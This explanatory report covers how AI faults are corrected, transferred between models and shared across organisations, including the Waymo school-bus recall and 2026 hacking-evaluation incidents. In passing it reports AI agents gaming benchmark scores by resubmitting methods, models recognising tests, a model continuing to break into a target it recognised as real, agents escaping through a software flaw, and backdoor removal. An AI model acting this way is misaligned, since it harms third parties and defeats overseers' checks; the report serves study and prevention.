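- obeying jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) and prompt injection
- power seeking and reward hacking
- social bias and privacy violations

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated

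gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If the original score was 0.4 and the new one is 0.7, the method has closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so an agent couldn't do well by solving one benchmark and neglecting another. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and a benchmark with no improvement brings the overall score to zero.

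The program also rejected any method that clearly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' own data. Most of their methods built training examples partly from the target model's own answers. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with edits to an activation direction associated with refusal.

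For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced the fault in almost all of the simulated conversations. The methods did not eliminate the faults. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

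To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge a serious caveat to the comparison. The human researchers couldn't see their results and try again, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if all the automated methods were equally good, random variation would make the top score higher than a typical one. The result shows that a large automated search can find useful methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour in model costs, but not that the agents have better ideas. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

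In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some relevant training, and the score covered only the same ten faults.

A monitor caught the agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. But the monitor used the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots.

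Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving developers falsely confident. They are mainly concerned with tasks that are hard to judge. Chen and colleagues chose faults with established benchmarks partly to avoid this difficulty, so their success doesn't resolve the concern. The shop's confusion over membership, for example, would have no benchmark until somebody discovered the problem and wrote one.

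### Checking the correction

A correction can pass a test of the original error and still be a bad one, so the shop needs several kinds of check. For example, an agent that refuses every refund after 30 days would handle the coat correctly but wrongly turn away every member with a later claim.

| What to check | An example for the refund | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The original case | The same customer, with the record as the agent first saw it | The correction doesn't work |
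| Paraphrases | "Login active", or the same request in other words | It works only for one wording |
| Related cases | A real member on day 45, and another on day 61 | It goes too far, or leaves related errors |
| Unrelated abilities | Exchanges, delivery questions and complaints | It has damaged something else |
| The cause | The agent's view of her membership, with the payment check switched off | Only the symptom has gone |

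Twenty successful reruns are weak evidence that a rare error has been fixed. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the shop would need about 300 runs without an error.

Checks for side effects must compare the corrected agent with the old one, because agents can fail tasks they have solved before even when nothing has changed. Luan and colleagues repeated the tasks from 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and the agents failed in 85 of the 162 attempts. The shop should therefore run the same cases with both versions, so that it doesn't mistake such failures for damage from the correction. If 12 of 200 refunds go wrong with the corrected agent and 11 go wrong when the shop reruns the old one, the correction probably didn't cause the problem.

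Whoever makes the correction shouldn't see all the test cases. Chen and colleagues found that improvements to a model on a single benchmark didn't carry over to others. They used several benchmarks during the search, a hidden one to choose among the leading methods, and the simulated conversations, which had played no part in that choice, as a final test. The shop could do this on a small scale by setting aside some past refunds before anyone edits the instructions and testing on them only once.

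A model may also learn to pass the checks. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model better at recognising tests or more likely to refuse harmless requests. Either change could raise a safety score without making the model more useful or trustworthy in ordinary work. Test cases should therefore look like real conversations and include many requests that the model should fulfil.

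To find out whether the cause is gone, the shop has to test more than the payment. It could switch off the payment check in a test copy and rerun the agent, or give the agent another task that depends on membership, such as deciding who gets free delivery. If the agent still treats every active account as a membership, the payment check has stopped one kind of loss but the cause remains. Someone with access to the model's weights could also repeat the activation patching to see whether the words "account: active" still push the model towards "yes".

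The shop might reasonably accept a correction that treats only the symptom if the agent uses membership for nothing else, but it would need to keep the tests and rerun them whenever the developer updates the model. Liao and Liang fine-tuned an agent once, then used the new version to choose repairs for the old one. The old agent's success rate was 0.55–0.60 lower than when they chose repairs using its own reruns, so even a closely related model can be a poor guide to whether a correction works.

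## Carrying a correction from one system to another

A correction is easiest to pass on when the other systems are copies of the first. If a developer corrects the model that the shop rents, every business using that version can get the change at once. A different model needs the correction in another form, and the less it has in common with the first, the more of the work somebody has to repeat.

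### One update for a whole fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, can send the same software update to all its driverless cars. In autumn 2025, some of these cars slowed or stopped for school buses, then drove past while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The software is designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. After a release dated 20 August changed how it predicted what other road users would do, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off.

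The first known case was on 22 September, soon after most of the fleet had received the release. Engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in such incidents. Waymo corrected the software on all 3,067 affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall in December.

The violations continued. Austin's school district, which has cameras on its buses, had counted 24 by mid-January. The latest four were on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district had also complained of five violations after 5 November. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that can't explain the four violations in December and January.

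One of the incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation agency, describes what happened on 12 January. The car stopped correctly and prompted a remote worker to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. The update may have worked here, but the worker's wrong answer led to the same result.

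The violations may have had several causes from the start. In its filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone had recorded 20 violations by then. The district's transport director also told School Transportation News that some cars hadn't stopped at all, which doesn't fit Waymo's explanation well (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The update didn't end the problem, but it may still have helped, because incidents had almost a year to accumulate after it, compared with under three months between the faulty release and the end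 of the rollout. Violations per thousand encounters with stopped school buses would be a better measure of its effect.

### Moving a weight change to a related model

Waymo could correct the whole fleet because every affected car had the same software. A change to particular weights can't be copied directly to a network in which those weights have different functions. In the two-weight model that scored customers for membership, training without the mislabelled record lowers the first weight by 0.4 and raises the second by 0.2. A network that gives exactly the same scores but stores the weights in the opposite order would need its first weight raised by 0.2 and its second lowered by 0.4.

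| Network | First weight | Second weight | Score with an active account but no fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 (account) | 0.8 (fee) | 0.4 |
| Original, corrected | 0 (account) | 1 (fee) | 0 |
| Other network | 0.8 (fee) | 0.4 (account) | 0.4 |
| Other network with the same change | 0.4 (fee) | 0.6 (account) | 0.6 |

The change that removes the error from the original network makes the error worse in the other one. Separately trained networks differ in much more than the order of their weights. They often have different numbers of weights too, in which case the change can't be added at all.

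Versions of the same model may be similar enough for this to work. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested a method that requires no new training:

difference = old version after fine-tuning − old version before fine-tuning

corrected new version = new version before fine-tuning + difference

They took the difference from Llama 3.0 and added it to Llama 3.1. Both models have 8 billion weights. The table gives scores out of 100.

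| Test | 3.1 before fine-tuning | 3.1 with the 3.0 difference | 3.0 after fine-tuning | 3.1 after its own fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 56.6 | 79.8 | 81.1 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 19.3 | 29.9 | 28.8 | 50.3 |
| Following instructions | 36.4 | 83.3 | 76.6 | 80.5 |
| General knowledge | 66.8 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 72.9 |

In competition mathematics, the transferred version did as well as its source, the fine-tuned Llama 3.0, which scored 28.8. It achieved less than half the gain from Llama 3.1's own fine-tuning, which raised the score to 50.3, but most of that shortfall is probably due to better fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 rather than a loss in transfer.

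An old correction can also be unnecessary. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on Turkish and added the resulting change in weights to Llama 3.1, which raised Llama 3.1's score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7 to 43.2. The same procedure for Sinhala lowered the score from 33.0 to 32.3, because Llama 3.1 was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. Anyone transferring a correction should first check whether the new model still has the fault.

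To find out how similar the versions must be, Lin and colleagues saved five copies of OLMo 2 from successive points in its original training and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics examples. The latest copy scored 65.5 on school mathematics before fine-tuning and 75.5 after. When they instead took the latest copy before fine-tuning and added the weight changes from fine-tuning the copy just before it, the score rose to 77.1. Adding the changes from the earliest copy lowered it to 19.6.

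They suggest that transfer works best when the two models are linearly connected, meaning that performance doesn't collapse as one set of weights changes into the other in a straight line. An engineer can check this by testing blends:

blended weights = (1 − α) × first model + α × second model

with α at, say, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the blends work about as well as the originals, a transfer has a better chance.

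These experiments transferred general skills. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) comes closer to transferring the repair of a single fault. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted during training, that makes a model misbehave. A weight difference that removed a backdoor from one image classifier also worked on classifiers trained on two other sets of images, provided they had the same kind of backdoor. That is encouraging for planted faults, which attackers may install in much the same way each time. But the shop's confusion over membership came from ordinary training and could take a different form in each model.

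### Mapping a steering direction into another model

A steering direction can't simply be copied to another model either, since the activations may have a different length and their entries different meanings. But researchers can learn a translation between the two sets of activations:

1. Give both models the same harmless texts and save the activations from one layer of each.
2. Fit a matrix M and a constant list b so that activations in the second model ≈ M × activations in the first + b.
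3. Multiply the steering direction d by M to get its equivalent in the second model.
4. Choose the strength of the change by testing the second model, then check the result on new cases.

The constant b drops out because steering is a change, not a position. If h is the first model's activations, adding d changes the translation by

(M(h + d) + b) − (Mh + b) = Md

Oozeer and colleagues showed in 2025 that learned maps of this kind can carry safety corrections from smaller models to larger ones. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on agents that use tools. They took directions associated with unsafe tool calls from models with 8 billion weights and mapped them to larger models in the same families. An unsafe tool call is a command that carries out a harmful request, sometimes alongside a written refusal. Subtracting the mapped direction reduced the rate of unsafe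 calls by 8 percentage points in a Ministral model with 14 billion weights and by 35 points in a Llama model with 70 billion. Scores on legitimate tool use changed by less than 3 points across all their experiments. They couldn't test a reduction in Qwen because it had made no relevant calls in the preliminary tests.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. When other language models judged the Llama responses, the estimated reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points, and no person checked the labels. In the opposite experiment, meant to make Llama less safe, a direction built from shuffled labels had a larger effect than the mapped one. Random directions had almost no effect, so the mapped direction wasn't just noise, but part of its effect may have been largely unrelated to the behaviour it was supposed to represent.

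Even within one model, a correction may need to be redone for another language. In the smaller Llama model, a direction taken from one language reduced unsafe calls by an average of 44 points in that language and 20 points in the others. Directions from other languages had the least effect in Hindi.

Moving between families is harder. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), a direction from a small Llama model worked much better in larger Llama models than in Qwen ones. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared two uses of a direction, detecting a concept and changing the model's behaviour. They moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion weights. For detection, they calculated

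share kept = (accuracy after transfer − 0.5) / (accuracy of the receiver's own detector − 0.5)

Accuracy here is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. If the receiver's own detector scores 0.90 and the transferred one scores 0.84, the share kept is 0.34 / 0.40, or 85%. The actual shares were between 81% and 91%. Steering kept less of its effect than detection did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

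A detector for an error may therefore be easier to transfer than a correction. A developer could use a transferred detector to flag doubtful refunds for a person to check, without trying to steer the model. The developer would still need access to the receiving model's activations.

### Corrections that any system can use

A description of the failure doesn't depend on either model's weights. The shop could give another retailer the coat refund as a test case, with an invented customer and the right answer, which is to refuse the refund. The other retailer can run the test on any model, but it has to adapt the record to its own database and change the number of days if its policy is different.

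| What somebody passes on | What the receiver has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test case | Adapt it and run it many times | It reveals the failure but doesn't correct it |
| Training examples | Fine-tune the model on them | They damage other abilities or carry unwanted traits |
| Filter or rule | Connect it to the same kind of input or action | It blocks correct decisions |
| Written lesson | Add it to the agent's instructions or memory | The agent ignores it or applies it in the wrong case |

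The OLMo experiment shows the advantage of passing on training examples instead of weight differences. Fine-tuning on the same examples improved all five copies, from 13.2 to 45.1 in the earliest and from 65.5 to 75.5 in the latest, but the weight differences often made distant copies worse. Passing on examples requires a new training run for each model. The receiver should find out which model wrote the examples, since subliminal learning can pass on traits that nobody can see in the text.

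Filters are quick to install, but their value depends on how common the fault is in the receiving system. Suppose a filter catches 90% of wrongful refunds and blocks 1% of proper ones. In a shop where 200 of 10,000 refunds are wrong, it stops 180 wrongful refunds and blocks 98 proper ones. In a shop where only 10 of 10,000 are wrong, it stops 9 and blocks about 100 proper ones. An exact rule, such as a membership check before payment, avoids most of these false alarms, but it needs a reliable membership record.

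Written lessons have the same weakness, since they can distract an agent that rarely makes the mistake. The receiver should test a borrowed lesson on the agent that will use it.

Test cases also need to cover the variety of real conditions. In December 2025, Austin's school district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. A test in a car park can reproduce the lights and stop arms, but not the traffic around a bus or a remote worker giving a wrong answer.

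### Whether other models make the same mistake

Sharing a test case is worthwhile only if other systems are likely to fail it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that their mistakes overlapped a great deal. On one set of leaderboard questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, as did larger and more accurate models, even those from different developers.

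Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for the same correct answer. Agreement also doesn't show that the models made the mistake in the same way internally, but that doesn't matter for a test case, which checks only what the system does. If one model mistakes an active account for a membership, there is good reason to try the same case on other models, even if they work differently internally.

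Overlapping errors also make a second model less useful as a safeguard. If the shop used another company's model to review refunds, that model might misread the record too and approve the payment.

### Staged release and rollback

A faulty correction can spread as widely as a good one. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, arrived in a routine software release. When Bonás and colleagues deliberately added their mapped direction instead of subtracting it, unsafe calls in a large Qwen model rose by 76 percentage points, so a sign error in applying a correction could do serious damage.

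Operators can limit this risk with a staged release, giving the change to a few systems first and to the rest if nothing goes wrong. This works well for common faults but poorly for rare ones. Waymo's safety chief told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that its cars have thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If the number is 3,000, spread evenly across the fleet, a new fault that appears in one encounter in 500 would occur about six times a week with the change on every car, and proportionally less often with it on only a few.

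| Share of cars with the new release | Encounters in a week | Chance of seeing the fault at least once | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 6% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 300 | 45% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 95% | 3 |
| 100% | 3,000 | Over 99% | 6 |

A week-long trial on 1% of the cars would probably not reveal the fault. Waymo's August release took several weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first known violation came after that. Running the new software on 1,500 recorded or simulated encounters before the release would give the same 95% chance of seeing the fault, if the simulation reproduced the conditions that cause it. Shared test cases are most useful here because they concentrate on situations that a small trial might not include.

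Releasing a correction slowly, unlike releasing a new feature slowly, leaves a known fault in use. According to the recall filing, the last citation that Waymo linked to the fault was on 14 November, nine days after the rollout began. Austin's school district had asked the company to stop driving while its school buses were running, but Waymo refused. Waymo chose differently a year later, after some of its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company stopped using US freeways while it worked on a remedy, after California had already barred its cars from freeways in the state.

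A rollback returns a system to its previous version. Going back to the software from before 20 August would probably have removed the school-bus fault, but it would also have removed every improvement in the release. Waymo chose to write a correction instead, and the rollout ended 56 days after the first known case. A rollback might have been much quicker, provided the old version still worked with the rest of the system.

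How easily an operator can undo a borrowed correction depends on its form. The operator can switch off a steering direction, delete a lesson or disconnect a filter. It can also subtract a weight difference, but if it has trained the model further since adding it, subtraction won't restore the earlier behaviour exactly, so it should keep a copy of the old weights. Undoing a correction doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out.

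When several companies adopt the same correction, they can stagger its installation. If the shop's membership check fails to recognise people who pay annually, and every retailer installs it on the same day, they will all refuse those customers at once. One retailer could instead try the check for a fortnight first, with some annual members among its test cases, so that the others can avoid the mistake.

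## Sharing findings between organisations

Waymo could correct its own cars, and the shop could give a test case to a friendly retailer. Between rival companies, the first difficulty is getting the information at all. To act on somebody else's incident, a developer needs four things:

- **The conditions.** For the refund, these are the model version, the instructions, the date of delivery and the line "account: active".
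- **The causal account.** The shop would report that rewording the line cut wrongful payments from 18 in 20 reruns to 2.
- **A reproducible test.** This is the invented customer, with the right decision and the number of reruns.
- **The correction.** The payment system now checks membership, and the shop would say how many proper refunds this blocked by mistake.

The test is the most useful of the four because the receiving organisation can run it even if the explanation of the cause is wrong. But a description of the conditions alone can be enough to start a search, as happened in July 2026.

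### One contractor and four AI companies

Irregular is a company that tests how well AI models can hack. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. During these exercises in 2026, models from four companies broke into the systems of real organisations. These incidents were separate from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

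| Company | Date of the breaches | Public disclosure | What its models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 30 July | Broke into three organisations in three different exercises |
| OpenAI | Not stated | 4 August | Broke into a website whose domain matched a fictional target's name |
| Meta | Not stated | 5 August | Exploited a weakness in another company's service |
| Google | May | 18 September | Guessed a password at one company and used credentials found online to enter two others |

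The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models' prompt said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. OpenAI (2026) describes the same fault. Meta has said much less and didn't give the date of its incident, according to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026). Google confirmed its three breaches only after The Wall Street Journal reported them, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

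Irregular says all of these were one issue. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that when Meta made its disclosure, the contractor called it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had described. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single exercise, in which a fictional company's name happened to match a real domain. Models from several developers attacked that domain.

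This explanation doesn't fit all the facts, because the matching name played a part in only one of the three exercises Anthropic describes. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an unreleased model couldn't reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. A better choice of name wouldn't have prevented either of these incidents, but closing the internet connection would have prevented all three. The open connection is therefore the common cause, and the matching name is an additional cause in one case.

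The distinction affects the correction, because one of Irregular's proposals, rechecking fictional names before every run, would not close an open connection. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objects that "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also points out that Irregular gave no dates and no way for outsiders to check its improvements. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported that month on breaches in its own tests, giving the number of incidents, the models involved and the times of detection.

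Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that a single misconfigured environment is a matter of supplier management, not of what the models can do. That is right about how the models got online, but it doesn't account for what they did next, which differed between models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Anthropic's unreleased model stopped when it worked this out, and Google says Gemini stopped too. A developer told only about the connection would not learn that its own model might carry on after recognising a real target.

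### Whether earlier notice could have helped

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular, a contractor, on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. Within eight days, OpenAI's disclosure had led to the discovery of another incident involving its own models.

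This is good evidence that sharing findings works even when the causes differ. OpenAI's agents had escaped through an unknown software flaw and Anthropic's models had found an open connection, but the news was still useful because it gave Anthropic a reason to look.

If somebody had noticed the first breach in April and passed on the warning as quickly, Irregular could probably have closed the connection before at least some of Google's breaches in May. Anthropic might also have avoided some of its own later breaches. Without the dates of Meta's and OpenAI's incidents, nobody can say whether an earlier warning could have prevented those. The main failure in April was in monitoring, because none of the companies had noticed anything and so none had a warning to share.

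Pooling results would make rare faults easier to notice. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Suppose the rate is exactly that, and each of four companies runs 5,000:

chance that one company's runs include a breach = 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

chance that the combined runs do = 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Somebody still has to recognise the breach in the logs, which is hard in a hacking test because nearly everything the model does looks suspicious.

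Google's silence after July probably did less harm than the missed warnings in spring. Irregular says it had told the relevant developers by late July and corrected the fault, and anyone else could read Anthropic's account. But for seven weeks the public count was too low. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether other clients had been affected. Irregular later wrote that it had timed its own findings to follow statements from "all relevant customers", though Google had apparently not yet made one.

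### What the existing channels carry

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, meant to help them learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority. Most channels do only one of these, and few supply all four things a developer needs.

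| Channel | Conditions | Causal account | Reproducible test | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | What the press reported | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| OECD reporting framework | Partly, mostly in optional fields | Only if the reporter adds one | Not its purpose | Only if the reporter adds one |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
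| Flaw reports proposed by Longpre and colleagues | Yes | If known | Yes, where possible | Left to the developer |
| US government practices of October 2026 | Yes | Yes | Transcripts from which to build one | Yes, as lessons learned |

The AI Incident Database is a public collection built largely from news stories. It is useful for checking whether a kind of failure has happened before, but journalists seldom have the prompt or the logs. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The framework should make reports from different countries easier to compare and count, but it won't necessarily help an engineer reproduce a fault.

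The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include all four companies in the Irregular incidents. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They could use it to share everything on the list, but outsiders can't see what they share. According to OpenAI's published account, the warning came from Irregular.

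*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) draws on computer security to propose a standard report for flaws in general-purpose AI, legal protection for outside researchers who follow agreed rules, and a coordination centre that would send each report to every developer whose system might share the flaw. The centre is the most valuable part, because the person who finds a flaw in one model usually can't tell which others have it. It would have helped less with the Irregular incidents, where the fault was in a private test that no outsider could examine.

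To warn its clients, a contractor also needs to know who used the faulty set-up. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends that every evaluation leave a "receipt" that would let the contractor find this out months later. An investigator needs the same sort of record to reconstruct a decision, and any company could require one in its next contract.

### What the law requires

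Legal duties to report are recent, and they differ in what sets them off.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Causal analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | The provider must investigate; no duty to publish |
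| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A model with systemic risk is involved in similar harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach; a final report within 60 days of resolution | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Required; no duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or certain dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Not required; the state publishes anonymised summaries |
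| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Not required |

Article 73 will have little practical effect until the EU's postponed high-risk rules apply. It sensibly bars the provider from altering the system before informing the authorities if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The reporting deadline applies even without proof that the system caused the harm, since a reasonable likelihood is enough.

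The incident reports under the code of practice come closest to what another developer needs. A company that follows the code has to describe the chain of events, the model's outputs, the inputs and any safeguards that failed. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. However, the reports go to officials, who are not required to pass the causes on to other developers.

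California's law would probably not have covered the Irregular incidents, since nobody reported a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. Even when the law covers an incident, the report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. The European code might have covered the incidents as cyberattacks, although it is less clear whether it applies to models still in testing. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google notified authorities but does not name them.

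The main change since the beginning of October is voluntary guidance that three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published on 16 October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. It defines a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Defining near-misses is valuable because they are usually more common than accidents and can have the same causes.

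The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes practices that include sharing timelines and transcripts with the affected parties, and lessons with model developers and testing companies. Developers would also voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to two agencies and explain the agent's actions. To check a correction, they could replay the incident and see whether the new controls catch it.

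The definition of a control incident leaves out failures where an agent obeys a prompt injection, because it treats the agent as instructed, though these may still count as ordinary cybersecurity incidents. Such failures are especially worth sharing because an attacker's hidden instructions may work on many companies' agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of a security company, objects that the guidance is written for developers when many of the organisations harmed aren't developers.

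In November, Thallam (2026) argued in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that long-established security standards could have prevented the test failures and that Congress could create an incident-reporting regime.

### What aviation has that AI lacks

Independent aviation investigators can examine an accident without being invited, whereas METR needed OpenAI's agreement to carry out its review. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a similar review with METR. European officials can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, but Europe has no AI equivalent of an accident investigation agency that publishes its findings.

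Pilots and other aviation staff can also report their own mistakes confidentially. In the United States, NASA has run such a system since 1976 and removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The regulator, the FAA, generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection excludes crimes and accidents. The October guidance for AI invites near-miss reports but offers no similar protection. California protects certain employees from retaliation if they report serious dangers, but this gives their company no reason to report them.

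Aviation regulators can make a correction compulsory. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which everyone who operates the affected type of aircraft must follow. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, but that order applies to one developer's product. No AI regulator routinely orders every company with the same fault to make a specific correction.

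A correction can be compulsory and still leave the fault in place. Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots, but the faulty flight-control software stayed in service. A second 737 MAX crashed the following March, killing 157 people.

The comparison with aviation is weakest where it depends on identical machines. An aviation directive can name a part because every aircraft of that type has it, but two language models may make the same mistake through different internal mechanisms, so an AI directive would usually have to specify a test to pass. The Irregular fault was an exception because it was more like a maintenance firm's error affecting four airlines. An order to check the network connection would have suited all four companies.

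Crashes are also hard to miss, but the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. An agency that waited for victims to report them would have had nothing to investigate. An aviation inquiry can take a year because the aircraft will fly for decades, but a developer may replace an AI model twice within that year. AI investigators would need to publish early findings and correct them later.

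### Reasons to withhold, and what repetition costs

Companies have some good reasons to withhold details. When OpenAI found that its agents had used an unknown flaw in another company's software, it told the maker privately so that the maker could patch it. Publishing the method first would have helped attackers. In the Irregular tests, by contrast, the models mostly used well-known methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and exposed credentials. The sensitive detail was the victims' identities, because naming an organisation with poor security invites further attacks. Anthropic gave this as its reason for withholding most transcripts.

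Trade secrets are more a reason to edit a report than to withhold it. A full test scenario is valuable to the contractor, and publishing it could spoil the test if future models train on the answers. But another developer could have checked its own tests after reading one sentence saying that supposedly isolated machines were online. Irregular itself asks for a framework, agreed in advance, for sharing transcripts and other evidence.

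Liability is harder to deal with, because a candid account of what caused an error could become evidence in court. The Record also notes possible questions under computer misuse and data protection law. Limited protection for prompt reports would make organisations less afraid to share what they find. It should cover the act of reporting but not the harm itself, since victims would otherwise bear the losses from errors that the industry learns from.

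Google gave a different reason, saying it didn't need to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). This is a weak argument, because Gemini had already entered three companies' systems by the time it stopped. If Gemini did stop reliably where Claude Opus 4.7 hadn't, other developers would have had even more reason to want the details.

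Silence also harms people outside the industry. Anthropic's earliest breach was in April and it notified the affected organisations on 27 July, so at least one victim went 88 days or more without a warning. An organisation can't replace a stolen password it doesn't know about. The notice to victims should therefore go out first, within days and without waiting for a causal analysis. A short warning to other users of the same set-up can follow at once. The full account can take longer if somebody has set a date for it.
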